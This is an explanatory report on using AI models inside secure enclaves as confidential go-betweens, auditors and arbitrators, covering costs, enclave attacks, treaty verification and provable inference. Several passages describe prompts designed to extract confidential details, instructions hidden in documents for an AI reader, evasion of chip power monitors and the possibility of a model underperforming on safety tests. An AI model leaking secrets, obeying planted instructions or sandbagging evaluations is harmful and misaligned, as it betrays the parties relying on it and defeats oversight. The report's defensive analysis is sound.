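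An **AI model as a trusted go-between** can answer questions that nobody knows how to write as a formula. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, describes research groups that want to know whether they are working on the same question without revealing their projects. The groups agree on a model, a prompt, the kind of input it accepts and the answers it may give, such as only yes or no. The model then reads every group's project list and gives its answer. It must keep no memory of the lists and have no way to send out anything except that answer, so for now it would probably run inside an enclave. The groups have to trust both the enclave and the model's judgment.

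That judgment can be poor. Shumailov and his co-authors tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on a mathematical version of the wedding problem. They gave it a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, each with a proposed colouring of the points in three colours, and asked whether any connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. It recognised 14% of the valid colourings, although 83% of those it approved were valid. Newer models would presumably do better, but a few lines of ordinary code would make no mistakes. The model was also better at writing such code than at checking the colours itself. A go-between should therefore interpret the documents and leave exact calculations to a program.

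### What each method costs

Cryptography adds little time to short calculations but makes language models very slow. Duddu and He (2026) report in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that multi-party computation takes about five minutes per token on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 100-word verdict would take around 11 hours. Another technique, which calculates directly on encrypted data, took about ten minutes to process one short text with a much smaller model. An enclave adds less than 7% to the normal running time.

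| Method | What users must trust | Good for | Language models today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | One exact fact about a secret | Hundreds of seconds per token or worse |
| Multi-party computation | The mathematics, and sometimes that participants don't collude | Totals, comparisons and overlaps between lists | About five minutes per token at 7 billion parameters |
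| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the machine's guardian and the program | Any program | Under 7% slower than normal |
| AI go-between in an enclave | All of the above for enclaves, plus the model's judgment | Questions about the meaning of documents | Tested at 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 10 to 40 seconds per answer with leak checks |

Larger models can also run in enclaves, and the big cloud companies already rent out suitable machines. The harder limit is on which models people can check. Anyone can compare a fingerprint, but Shumailov and his co-authors point out that a full inspection requires access to the model and its software, which companies often keep secret.

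### Selling an idea inside an enclave

Stephenson and his co-authors designed an arrangement for selling inventions called an NDAI agreement, a play on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). The inventor and the investor each send an AI delegate into an enclave. The investor's delegate has a budget. The inventor's delegate reveals the invention, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the investor receives the invention and pays the inventor. If either refuses, the program deletes everything, including the conversation.

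Suppose an idea is worth 100 to the investor, while the inventor could earn 40 from it elsewhere. Without protection, the investor could look at the idea, use it and pay nothing. The inventor expects this, keeps the idea secret and earns 40, so no sale takes place and 60 is lost. In the enclave, the investor can't have the idea without paying. If the delegates split the extra 60 equally, the price is 40 + 30 = 70, and the investor is left with 30. More generally, if an idea is worth *V* to the investor and the inventor could earn a fraction *a* of that elsewhere, the price is

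$$P = \frac{1+a}{2}\,V.$$

The arrangement can tolerate mistakes by the delegates. The inventor's delegate rejects anything below 70, and the budget limits how much the investor's delegate can overpay. In one calculation, with the inventor's share at 60%, the investor could expect to gain until the pricing errors reached 0.6, on a scale where the best possible idea is worth 1. Without a budget limit, the expected gain disappeared at 0.4.

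The result assumes that the delegates can read the idea's value from the documents, which removes the private information behind Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on bargaining. But if the idea is worth 100 to this investor only because of an unannounced factory, the investor's delegate has a reason to hide the factory and offer 50. The enclave prevents theft, but it doesn't stop this kind of bluffing. Documents also can't settle every question about an invention. An AI could have studied Harrison's drawings, but it took a voyage to show that his clock kept time at sea.

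Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a chip, but they give a buyer only a list of proven facts. Stephenson and his co-authors imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. After paying, the buyer discovers that it is an elephant. Every proof was correct, but the buyer didn't know which other questions to ask. The main advantage of an AI reader is that it sees the whole product and so knows what to ask.

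The inventor's delegate also has to be willing to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten AI models play inventors' delegates answering an investor's questions about ten imaginary inventions. Another model scored how much they revealed, from 0 to 1:

| What the delegate was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
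| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check succeeded | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models more secretive, as it should. A successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed far more (0.64, up from 0.24), while GPT-4o revealed far less. More worryingly, a bare claim about security raised disclosure on average, and any dishonest buyer can make such a claim. The experiment used no real enclave or attestations, but a delegate in a real enclave would also see only text. A simple precaution is to have ordinary software check the attestation before the delegate receives the secret, so that the secret's safety doesn't depend on the delegate's judgment.

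Bottazzi and Park had earlier given AI players of the board game Diplomacy a private place to negotiate, expecting more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. These models often didn't use the protection they had, although the economic theory assumes that delegates will.

### Markets where the buyer looks and forgets

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market for smaller purchases, in which AI agents bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. A buyer's agent could read a whole passage before deciding. If it paid, it could use the passage to write its answer and think of follow-up questions. If it declined, the software deleted the passage from its memory.

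Agents that could inspect passages before buying them chose better than agents that saw only the titles of papers and sections. With inspection, GPT-4 bought only the most relevant passage about 17% more often, compared with 18% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-3.5. Inspection also gave Llama 2 buyers better answers for the same money, especially when they spent more. Without it, their answers stopped improving after about $50 of the market's play money. GPT-4 judged the answers, and on a sample of 50 it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

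GPT-3.5 agents also often bought two rewordings of the same passage unless the researchers made them argue both sides first. Llama 2 agents tended to avoid cheap passages, perhaps because they took a low price as a sign of low quality. The order of the offers influenced all three models' choices. These models date from 2023, and better ones would probably choose more sensibly. But the study can't show that forgetting would work in a real market, because the researchers controlled the software and no buyer tried to keep a copy.

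Inspection doesn't stop a seller from leaving things out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a numerical example that could apply to the sale of engineers' reports on a bridge. The buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge needs major repairs. One report would raise this to 40%. A second, explaining that some of the cracks are old and harmless, would bring it down to 20%. The seller has both reports. If buyers pay more for information that changes their minds more, the seller earns more by offering only the first.

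Their remedy is to let the buyer's agent, before it pays for the first report, shop among other sellers for documents that put the report in context. At every later step, the agent has to remember what it bought. Suppose it learns that raw beans are toxic, that rice is unhealthy and that boiling makes beans safe. If it uses the fact about boiling only to decide which warnings to buy and then forgets it, it will choose rice for dinner when boiled beans would have been better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that a rational buyer who doesn't yet know what will be on offer would prefer their procedure to any other in which decisions use only information the buyer has paid for. But the procedure helps only if someone other than the seller has the missing context, such as the second report, and wants to sell it.

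### What the answer gives away

Even when a calculation is secret, its result can reveal private information to whoever receives it. Any two of the three colleagues who calculated their average salary can subtract their combined pay from the total and learn what the third earns. Two results that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. If ten employees earn £30,000 on average, and the average rises to £31,000 when an eleventh joins, the newcomer earns £41,000.

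A buyer who can keep asking whether the seller's lowest price is below some figure can work out that price in at most seven questions, if it is a whole number from 1 to 100. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on the questions and how many there will be. An AI reader that keeps no records can't enforce this limit by itself, because it has no way to check whether the same buyer asked something similar yesterday, so another part of the system has to count the questions.

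Differential privacy is a mathematical way of limiting such leaks from statistics about many people. The system adds random noise to each answer, enough that no answer becomes much more or less likely because of one person's data. For any possible answer, the requirement is

$$P(\text{answer with your data}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{answer without your data}),$$

and the same with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, your data can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most 1.11. The values of ε add up over repeated questions. After twenty answers the total is 2 and the factor could be as high as 7.4, so the operator sets a total in advance and stops answering when the questions have used it up. This works well for a census or a hospital's records. It is of little use for selling an invention, because an answer that hardly depended on the invention would tell the buyer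 nothing about it.

A zero-knowledge proof can still give away too much, because it confirms that a claim is true. Stephenson and his co-authors point out that during the Second World War, merely confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

An AI reader that answers in sentences can also be tricked into repeating the secret. Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on documents in which certain names and other details were confidential. The models hardly ever revealed these in response to ordinary questions, but when the questions were designed to extract them, two of the models revealed confidential details every time and the third did so more than half the time. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because the secret is revealed in the model's answer.

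Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions, and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Leaks fell to between 1% and 3% for the same kind of attack, and to at most 5% for questions that asked for the secret indirectly. A model of the same type as the checker helped to score the results, so the scoring may have missed some of the leaks that the checker missed. Someone who could make thirty attempts, each with an independent 3% chance of success, would have about a 60% chance of getting something. For a valuable secret, it is safer to allow only a yes or a no, since neither can contain a name.

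### Documents written to fool the reader

An enclave can prove which program read a document but not that the document is true. An inventor can submit made-up test results, and a tenant can submit a fake payslip. A digital signature from someone with no reason to lie helps. If the tenant's bank signs her statements, the program can check the signature to detect whether she changed the figures. Duddu and He mention an earlier system, πCreds, in which a language model inside an enclave reads authenticated documents and certifies facts about them. But often nobody else has checked an inventor's most valuable claims.

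Sellers can also hide instructions to the AI in their documents, as losing parties might in arbitration, and a public model makes this easier. Shumailov and his co-authors acknowledge that people can fully inspect a model only if it is public, but that attackers can then practise on their own copy. A dishonest inventor could rewrite the documents a thousand times at home until the model produced a favourable assessment, and then enter the enclave once.

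In an NDAI sale, the investor at least receives the invention after paying and may discover the fraud. Delaying payment for a month would allow time for this, but it would also let the investor copy the idea and then claim to be dissatisfied, which is Arrow's paradox again. If there is no sale, the program deletes the documents, so nobody can investigate what was in them. This deletion would also help companies that want to fix prices without leaving a record.

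### What the attacks on enclaves showed

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from enclaves on machines the attacker can physically access. The equipment cost less than $1,000 for TEE.fail and about $50 for Battering RAM. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both attacks exploit the way current chips encrypt memory, and a proper fix requires hardware changes. Owners of affected machines can't get that fix through a software update.

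*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that TEE.fail also obtained a key that Intel's TDX enclaves rely on for attestation. This is more serious than reading the contents of one enclave, because someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. Even users who had carefully checked the attestation would then send it their secrets.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The chip uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestations. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, lists other attacks from 2024 and 2025. These attacks suggest that users should expect further breaches, and shouldn't put a secret in an enclave if a leak would ruin them.

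*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are better protected against physical attacks, so an inventor would be unwise to send a secret to an enclave in the investor's office. An ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the program but not the building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) covers ways to assure users that their program is running in a data centre, and Stephenson and his co-authors recommend adding something similar. The data centre's operator then becomes another party everyone has to trust.

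Stephenson and his co-authors also suggest dividing a secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each break-in has a probability *p* of being detected, one detection exposes the whole group, and each provider would then pay a penalty *C*. Stealing doesn't pay if the secret is worth no more than

$$k\,C\;\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k}.$$

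If the chance of detection is one half, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to *C*, and three providers can hold one worth up to 21*C*. These figures assume that break-ins are detected independently and that the thief fears the penalty. A flaw in a chip that all three use could let one outsider into every enclave unnoticed. The AI must also read the whole document to judge it, so dividing the secret protects it better in storage than while it is being read.

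### What people could use now

ARIA suggests choosing the method based on how much is at risk. Secure hardware is practical today but offers weaker guarantees, so it suits low-stakes interactions. Cryptography suits higher-stakes ones if the calculation is simple or the users can wait.

By that standard, zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation are ready for exact questions about well-organised records. A tenant whose employer signs her payslips could prove that she earns enough to rent a flat, and two charities could count the donors they share. The main obstacle is getting employers and banks to issue signed records in a common format.

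An AI reader in a data-centre enclave is good enough for secrets that would be embarrassing or moderately expensive to leak. It could tell two research groups whether their projects overlap, or tell a buyer and a seller whether their price limits leave room for a deal. People now often email this kind of information to each other or paste it into a chatbot whose operator may be able to read it, and an enclave is safer than either. The enclave's operator should restrict the answers, limit the number of questions and check the attestation with ordinary software.

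NDAI agreements are not ready for very valuable inventions. The case for them is based on an economic model, and Bottazzi and Park's tests suggest that delegates don't yet behave as the model requires. An inventor could still use an enclave and also sign a normal confidentiality agreement, to keep the right to sue if the hardware fails. Governments that want to verify a treaty face a harder problem, because the state under inspection may have the machine on its own territory and far more than $1,000 to spend on opening it.

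## AI inspectors that check promises without exposing secrets

Many agreements depend on promises that someone has to keep for years. A clothing maker might promise a retailer that none of its cotton comes from farms that use forced labour. The retailer wants to see the invoices, but they name the maker's suppliers, and the retailer could then buy from them directly. Governments have the same problem when they want to check a rival's weapons. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests using AI systems as arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they see.

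### A confidential audit, step by step

In Forethought's design, an audit of the clothing maker would go roughly like this:

1. The maker and the retailer choose an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer.
2. The maker gives it access to all of its records.
3. The auditor reads them and asks for anything that seems to be missing, such as the delivery notes for March.
4. Both companies receive the same report, with the answers, an assessment of how complete the records were, and any signs that someone tried to mislead the auditor.
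5. The operator deletes the maker's data.

If both companies trust the operator, the auditor can run on an ordinary computer. Otherwise, it can run in a secure enclave, though recent attacks have exposed weaknesses in enclaves.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that audits software. The auditor may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits, too few to reveal a typical 256-bit encryption key. The owner supplies a fingerprint of every file before the audit starts, so it can't swap a file partway through. There is also a detailed report that only the owner can decrypt, for example to defend itself in court after a wrong verdict.

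Rowstron tested the system on 21 research papers and their published code, asking whether the code did what the paper described. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system rejected every pair. That is an easy test, since a dishonest company would present something nearly right. But the system also detected that Rowstron's own software lacked some safeguards described in a draft of his paper. Its answers were less stable when the questions were vaguer. On whether code was complete, of production quality or cryptographically correct, 18 of its 63 answers changed when only the accompanying paper was different. The prototype only imitated an enclave and sent material to an outside AI model, and Rowstron didn't check every verdict by hand.

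### Missing records, forged records and false alarms

Missing records are the most serious problem. If the maker buys forced-labour cotton through a separate company, its own books may be accurate. Fingerprints show that nobody changed the files during the audit, but not that the owner handed over all of them. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing quantities. If the maker sold 500 tonnes of cotton shirts but bought only 400 tonnes of cotton, some purchases are missing. Reading the maker's accounting system directly also helps, because then nobody can pick out the convenient records beforehand.

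Forged records are easier to catch if someone outside the company holds records to check them against. An invoice should match the bank's record of the payment and the supplier's record of the sale. But AI makes it easy to write thousands of false documents that match each other, and the supplier may be part of the fraud.

False alarms can make even a very accurate auditor hard to use. Suppose the maker has a million purchase records, and 100 of them involve forced-labour cotton. The auditor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

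$$100 \times 0.99 = 99 \text{ real flags}, \qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false flags}.$$

Only about 9% of the flags are real, and a maker that had kept its promise completely would still get about 1,000. A person checking 1,099 flags at ten minutes each would need more than 180 hours and would see the supplier names that the audit was meant to protect.

A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave about 98 real flags and one false one. To keep the mistakes independent, the second check should use different evidence, such as bank records. The maker could also clear a flag by supplying a document inside the sealed system.

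Another option is to flag only the clearest cases. Suppose the auditor then finds half of the forbidden purchases and wrongly flags one honest record in 100,000. It would produce 50 correct flags and 10 false ones, enough to show that the maker broke its promise. But this rule would be a poor one for a treaty if a single document might contain the whole violation, because the auditor would miss that document half the time.

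### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Arms control offers a precedent. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that the objects it dismantles are real warheads, without revealing how to build one. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to do this with neutrons.

Inspectors send neutrons through the object towards a bank of detectors. The pattern of counts would normally reveal the design, so the host country secretly gives each detector a starting count that a genuine warhead will bring up to a fixed total. If the total is 1,000 and a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a certain detector, that detector starts at 700. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. A fake leaves some counts too high or too low.

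The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors require the host to prepare two sets of detectors, then choose at random which set to use on the object and which on a reference warhead. If the host has adjusted one set for a fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of catching the cheating in each round, and about a 97% chance after five rounds.

This proves only that the object matches the reference. If the reference is a fake, objects that match it may be fakes too. Inspectors could reduce that risk by picking the reference from missiles on active duty, which a country is unlikely to arm with dummies.

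Philippe and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes. Their system could check whether two arrangements matched without revealing either one. They used detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles in a gel, because electronics might conceal a way to record or falsify the counts. The experiment supports the physics, but rival states would still have to agree on the equipment and the reference object. An AI auditor can handle far more complicated questions than these detectors can, but it is much harder for a suspicious government to inspect.

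### What an agreement about AI would have to check

An AI agreement might limit the computing power used in training, or require safety tests before companies widely release a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the checking into four questions:

- Did the declared models and outputs really come from the declared data and code?
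- Do those models have the required properties, such as acceptable results in safety tests?
- Do the declared uses account for all the computing in known data centres?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

Evidence that a country is keeping an AI agreement could come from security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The human sources could be used with relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. A determined state could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that checking many agreements is probably feasible even if the need arises very soon, given strong political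 will and some participation from the countries under inspection.

Safety testing is the use closest to having a working tool. The developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the test, because the developer could then train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both sides send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes the score with fingerprints of the model and the test. Customers can later confirm that they are using the model that got that score.

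Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype on a compressed model with 8 billion parameters. It processed about two tokens a second, compared with about 200 on an ordinary AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Much of the slowdown and extra cost came from running the model on general-purpose processors, and they think AI chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. An attested score still doesn't show that the test measures the right danger, or that the model didn't underperform on purpose.

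It also doesn't rule out that the developer is training another model elsewhere in the building. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip. The sensor recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, and software then flagged anything that looked different. In one test, the chip switched between permitted work and hidden training. The monitor caught all 188 training episodes that counted towards the result, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

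At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only one alarm, but inspectors would still have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any of them.

Corrupted recordings were a worse problem. The monitor's alarm threshold was set using recordings of about half an hour of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, without producing extra false alarms that might have revealed the tampering. A state that controlled the machines during the initial recording would have a strong reason to try this.

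Measuring how much computing took place is also harder than recognising what kind it was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a cheater could hide at least 41% of a machine's declared capacity from a power meter, because some calculations use much less electricity than others. If inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions, the most anyone could hide fell to about 6% in the best case. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to fingerprint everything that enters and leaves a cluster, which would help with such reruns, but the paper doesn't address how to keep out secret communication devices.

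A lasting halt to AI development would also have to cover research, since better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including code reviews, search warrants and whistleblowers, and judges that some aren't ready for use. An agreement signed in the next year or so would therefore have to rely mainly on people, with sensors and AI auditors supporting them.

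### Growing demand, few finished tools

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. As The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, they wanted support for an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They were not asking for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry. Axios wrote in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that no single company can risk slowing down alone. Each would need a way to know that its rivals had slowed down too.

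In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by outsiders, according to The Decoder. In September, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same.

An AI auditor needs evaluators inside the company to talk to staff, find out which questions matter, and check that it is reading the records the company actually uses. The AI could then repeat a few of those questions every week and release only yes-or-no answers. The evaluators would have to come back regularly to check that the company hadn't moved the relevant work elsewhere.

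So far, companies have promised more than the available tools can check. In late September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that President Trump presented it as a way for firms to "self-police". Kimpson's sensor tests also appeared after the letter, but they involved a single chip. Other researchers have released an open-source AI auditor that runs in a real enclave, though only as a demonstration. None of these lets one AI company confirm that another has slowed down.

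### Letting citizens inspect institutions

The same technique could help citizens check what public institutions tell them. After its Horizon accounting system showed money missing, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches. It insisted that Horizon was reliable, while engineers at Fujitsu, the system's supplier, kept records of its errors and could change branch accounts remotely. An AI system that continuously compared the Post Office's public claims with internal records might have flagged the contradiction years before the High Court ruled in 2019 that faults in Horizon could cause such shortfalls.

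An AI inspector that read only Horizon's own accounts would have supported the Post Office's case, because those accounts were the false evidence. Fujitsu held important error logs, so a right of access that covered only the Post Office might not have been enough. Somebody would also have had to act on the inspector's warning. Prosecutions continued after the magazine *Computer Weekly* reported branch managers' complaints in 2009.

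Oversight bodies that already have the legal right to see internal records could use AI now to read more of them. In the United States, inspectors general have this right within their own agencies. Continuous access would often need a new law, which the institutions being inspected would probably resist. Some of that resistance would be reasonable, since a false alarm could damage an honest department's reputation. The law should therefore let a department respond before anyone publishes a finding.

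Researchers could test the idea cheaply by giving an AI the records from the early years of the Horizon scandal, which the public inquiry has released, and counting how many real and imaginary contradictions it reports. But a fair test would need a less famous case, because current models have probably learned about the scandal in training, which would help them find the contradictions.

### Whether narrow answers prevent surveillance

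A system that can read all of an institution's records could also read everyone's messages. Forethought suggests that AI monitoring could ensure that people aren't building weapons, without the usual privacy problems of surveillance. The argument is that no human would see the data and only a narrow finding would leave the sealed system, much as a sniffer dog can detect explosives without revealing what else is in a suitcase.

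But a narrow finding may be what an abusive government wants. Rowstron's limit of 80 bits protects a large codebase, but a single yes-or-no answer can reveal whether an official has spoken to a journalist. In principle, 26 such answers can identify one person among 60 million.

An AI inspector's question is also easy to change. Editing one sentence could make a system that searches messages for bomb-making instructions search for plans to protest instead. Two companies can guard against this by requiring both signatures for any change, and attestation can show which questions the system is using, but a citizen has no such veto when the government changes the law.

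False alarms would also expose innocent people's messages to human readers. If a system wrongly flagged 0.1% of 60 million people, the police would have 60,000 innocent people to investigate, and would probably have to read their messages to clear them. Auditors can delete the data after a one-off audit, but continuous monitoring requires stored data that a later government or a thief might open. Automated surveillance would also need fewer human watchers, leaving fewer people who might refuse to take part or reveal what was happening. This kind of loss is one of the dangers described in the theory of gradual disempowerment.

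Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They propose restricting it to computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The limit on scale protects ordinary people more than a promise about what a sealed system will reveal, because the inspectors never collect their messages. An AI inspector is therefore much easier to justify in a data centre or a government department than in people's private lives.

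## What could be proved about an AI system's neutrality

People need to trust an AI arbitrator or inspector even when they dislike its answer. Suppose a tenant and a letting company disagree over a £900 deposit, and their contract sends the dispute to an AI arbitrator. The company brings it two hundred cases a year, while the tenant will probably use it once, so she has reason to wonder whether it favours its regular customer. "Provable neutrality", the first item on Douglas's list, would mean showing her that it doesn't, without her having to take the builder's word for it.

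The best-known standard comes from an essay on blockchains and institutions. Buterin (2020), in *credible neutrality*, calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't discriminate for or against anyone in particular. A rule that pays a fixed reward to whoever does a certain job passes. A rule that pays Bob a thousand coins for being a good programmer fails, even if Bob deserves them. Buterin gives four rules for designers:

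1. Don't write particular people or outcomes into the mechanism.
2. Publish the rules, and let anyone check that the mechanism follows them.
3. Keep it simple.
4. Don't change it too often.

Kleros, an online dispute-resolution service, claims to follow these rules in its court. A language model, with its billions of parameters, can't easily follow the third, simplicity. Buterin favors simplicity because a designer can probably tune a mechanism with fifty interacting parameters to produce almost any result, but can't do this with only two. Tessler and colleagues see the same difficulty in AI mediation: a model can handle almost any input because it doesn't follow fixed rules, but this also makes its decisions harder to accept as legitimate.

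It helps to split neutrality into separate claims, because the evidence for them differs so much.

| Claim | Best available support |
|---|---|
| The same program serves everyone | Proof, using a public fingerprint |
| The stated model produced this decision | Proof, for some models and at a price |
| Swapping the parties' names wouldn't change the decision | Tests, or proof if the designers build it in |
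| Nobody planted a hidden preference | Audits, which may find one but can't rule one out |
| The system is even-handed between political views | Argument about what that means, followed by tests |

### The same program for everyone

To support the first claim, the operator publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that can affect a decision, and an attestation shows that the machine is running the program with that fingerprint. The fingerprint has to cover the written instructions the model receives before each case. If it covered only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the operator could tell the same model to be generous to the company. The fingerprint should also appear in a public log that nobody can edit. Otherwise, the operator could show the tenant one fingerprint and the company another.

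A program can be the same for everyone and still contain the line "if the landlord is Smith Lettings, find for the landlord". If the operator publishes ordinary code, a competent reader will find that line. Publishing a model's weights doesn't help in the same way, because nobody can read a preference for Smith Lettings directly from billions of numbers. Open code can therefore satisfy Buterin's first rule for the procedure around the model, such as how it collects evidence or counts votes, but not for the model itself.

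His fourth rule is awkward for a different reason. A tenancy agreement signed in 2026 might lead to a dispute in 2028. If the contract fixes the model's fingerprint, the parties may be stuck with an outdated arbitrator, but if the operator may substitute a newer model, it can learn which kinds of case its best customers tend to lose and then choose a model that favours them. A reasonable compromise would let the operator update the model on fixed dates, for all customers at once, and let either party insist on the version named in the contract.

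### Proving which model made the decision

An operator might promise a well-tested model and secretly use a cheaper one, or edit the ruling after the model has written it. Attestation from a secure enclave can rule this out and takes little extra computation, but the tenant then has to trust the chip's maker and whoever guards the machine. A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) removes the need for that trust. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches to each decision a proof that this model produced it from the stated input.

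Until recently, such proofs were very slow. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checks that need less computation, cites a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves about 110 tokens per second on one high-end chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for any one token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system that handles smaller models but longer texts.

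| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters, all active |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
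| Time to check a proof on one processor core | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The two systems measure their overhead against different baselines, so those figures are only roughly comparable.

A fiftyfold overhead would make a free chatbot too expensive to run, but it hardly matters in a dispute over £900. Solberg estimates that a proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. A case file of about 12,000 words would be roughly 16,000 tokens, and proving it would take just under seven minutes and cost about 28 cents at the same rate. Sable does not hide the model's weights, but this is no problem if the arbitrator uses a model whose weights are already public. Such a model would be preferable anyway because outsiders can test it freely.

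Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the software or with the number of requests the machine handles at once, so the same input doesn't always give the same output. Both systems instead prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the provable model's top choice at every token. An operator therefore can't use the ordinary model to make a decision and then prove that decision later.

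The provable version of a model performs slightly worse than the original. In Solberg's tests, it chose the same next token as the original 32-billion-parameter model at 86.3% of positions. Provable versions of two newer models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Anyone testing the arbitrator for bias should test the provable version, since small changes in the calculations could change close decisions.

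A ruling can be misleading even when its proof is valid. Suppose the model writes that the company must return £900, less £400 for the carpet. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts truncated replies, so an operator could deliver the ruling without the deduction. Sable also proves that the model had finished its reply.

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the operator could also run a case repeatedly and keep the result it likes best. If the model would find for the tenant 70% of the time, an operator that secretly ran the case five times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one ruling for the company, and could prove that the model had produced it. Sable prevents this by taking its random numbers from a seed that depends on a number supplied by the client. FlashProve's standard test avoids randomness by checking for the most likely token. With either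 system, the parties still need to fix the instructions and the order of the documents beforehand, or the operator could try different versions of those.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes checking random samples of the calculations, which would let companies keep using their ordinary models. The design also commits the provider to its hidden instructions without revealing them. If a share σ of the work is wrong, *k* independent samples all miss it with probability

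$$(1-\sigma)^k.$$

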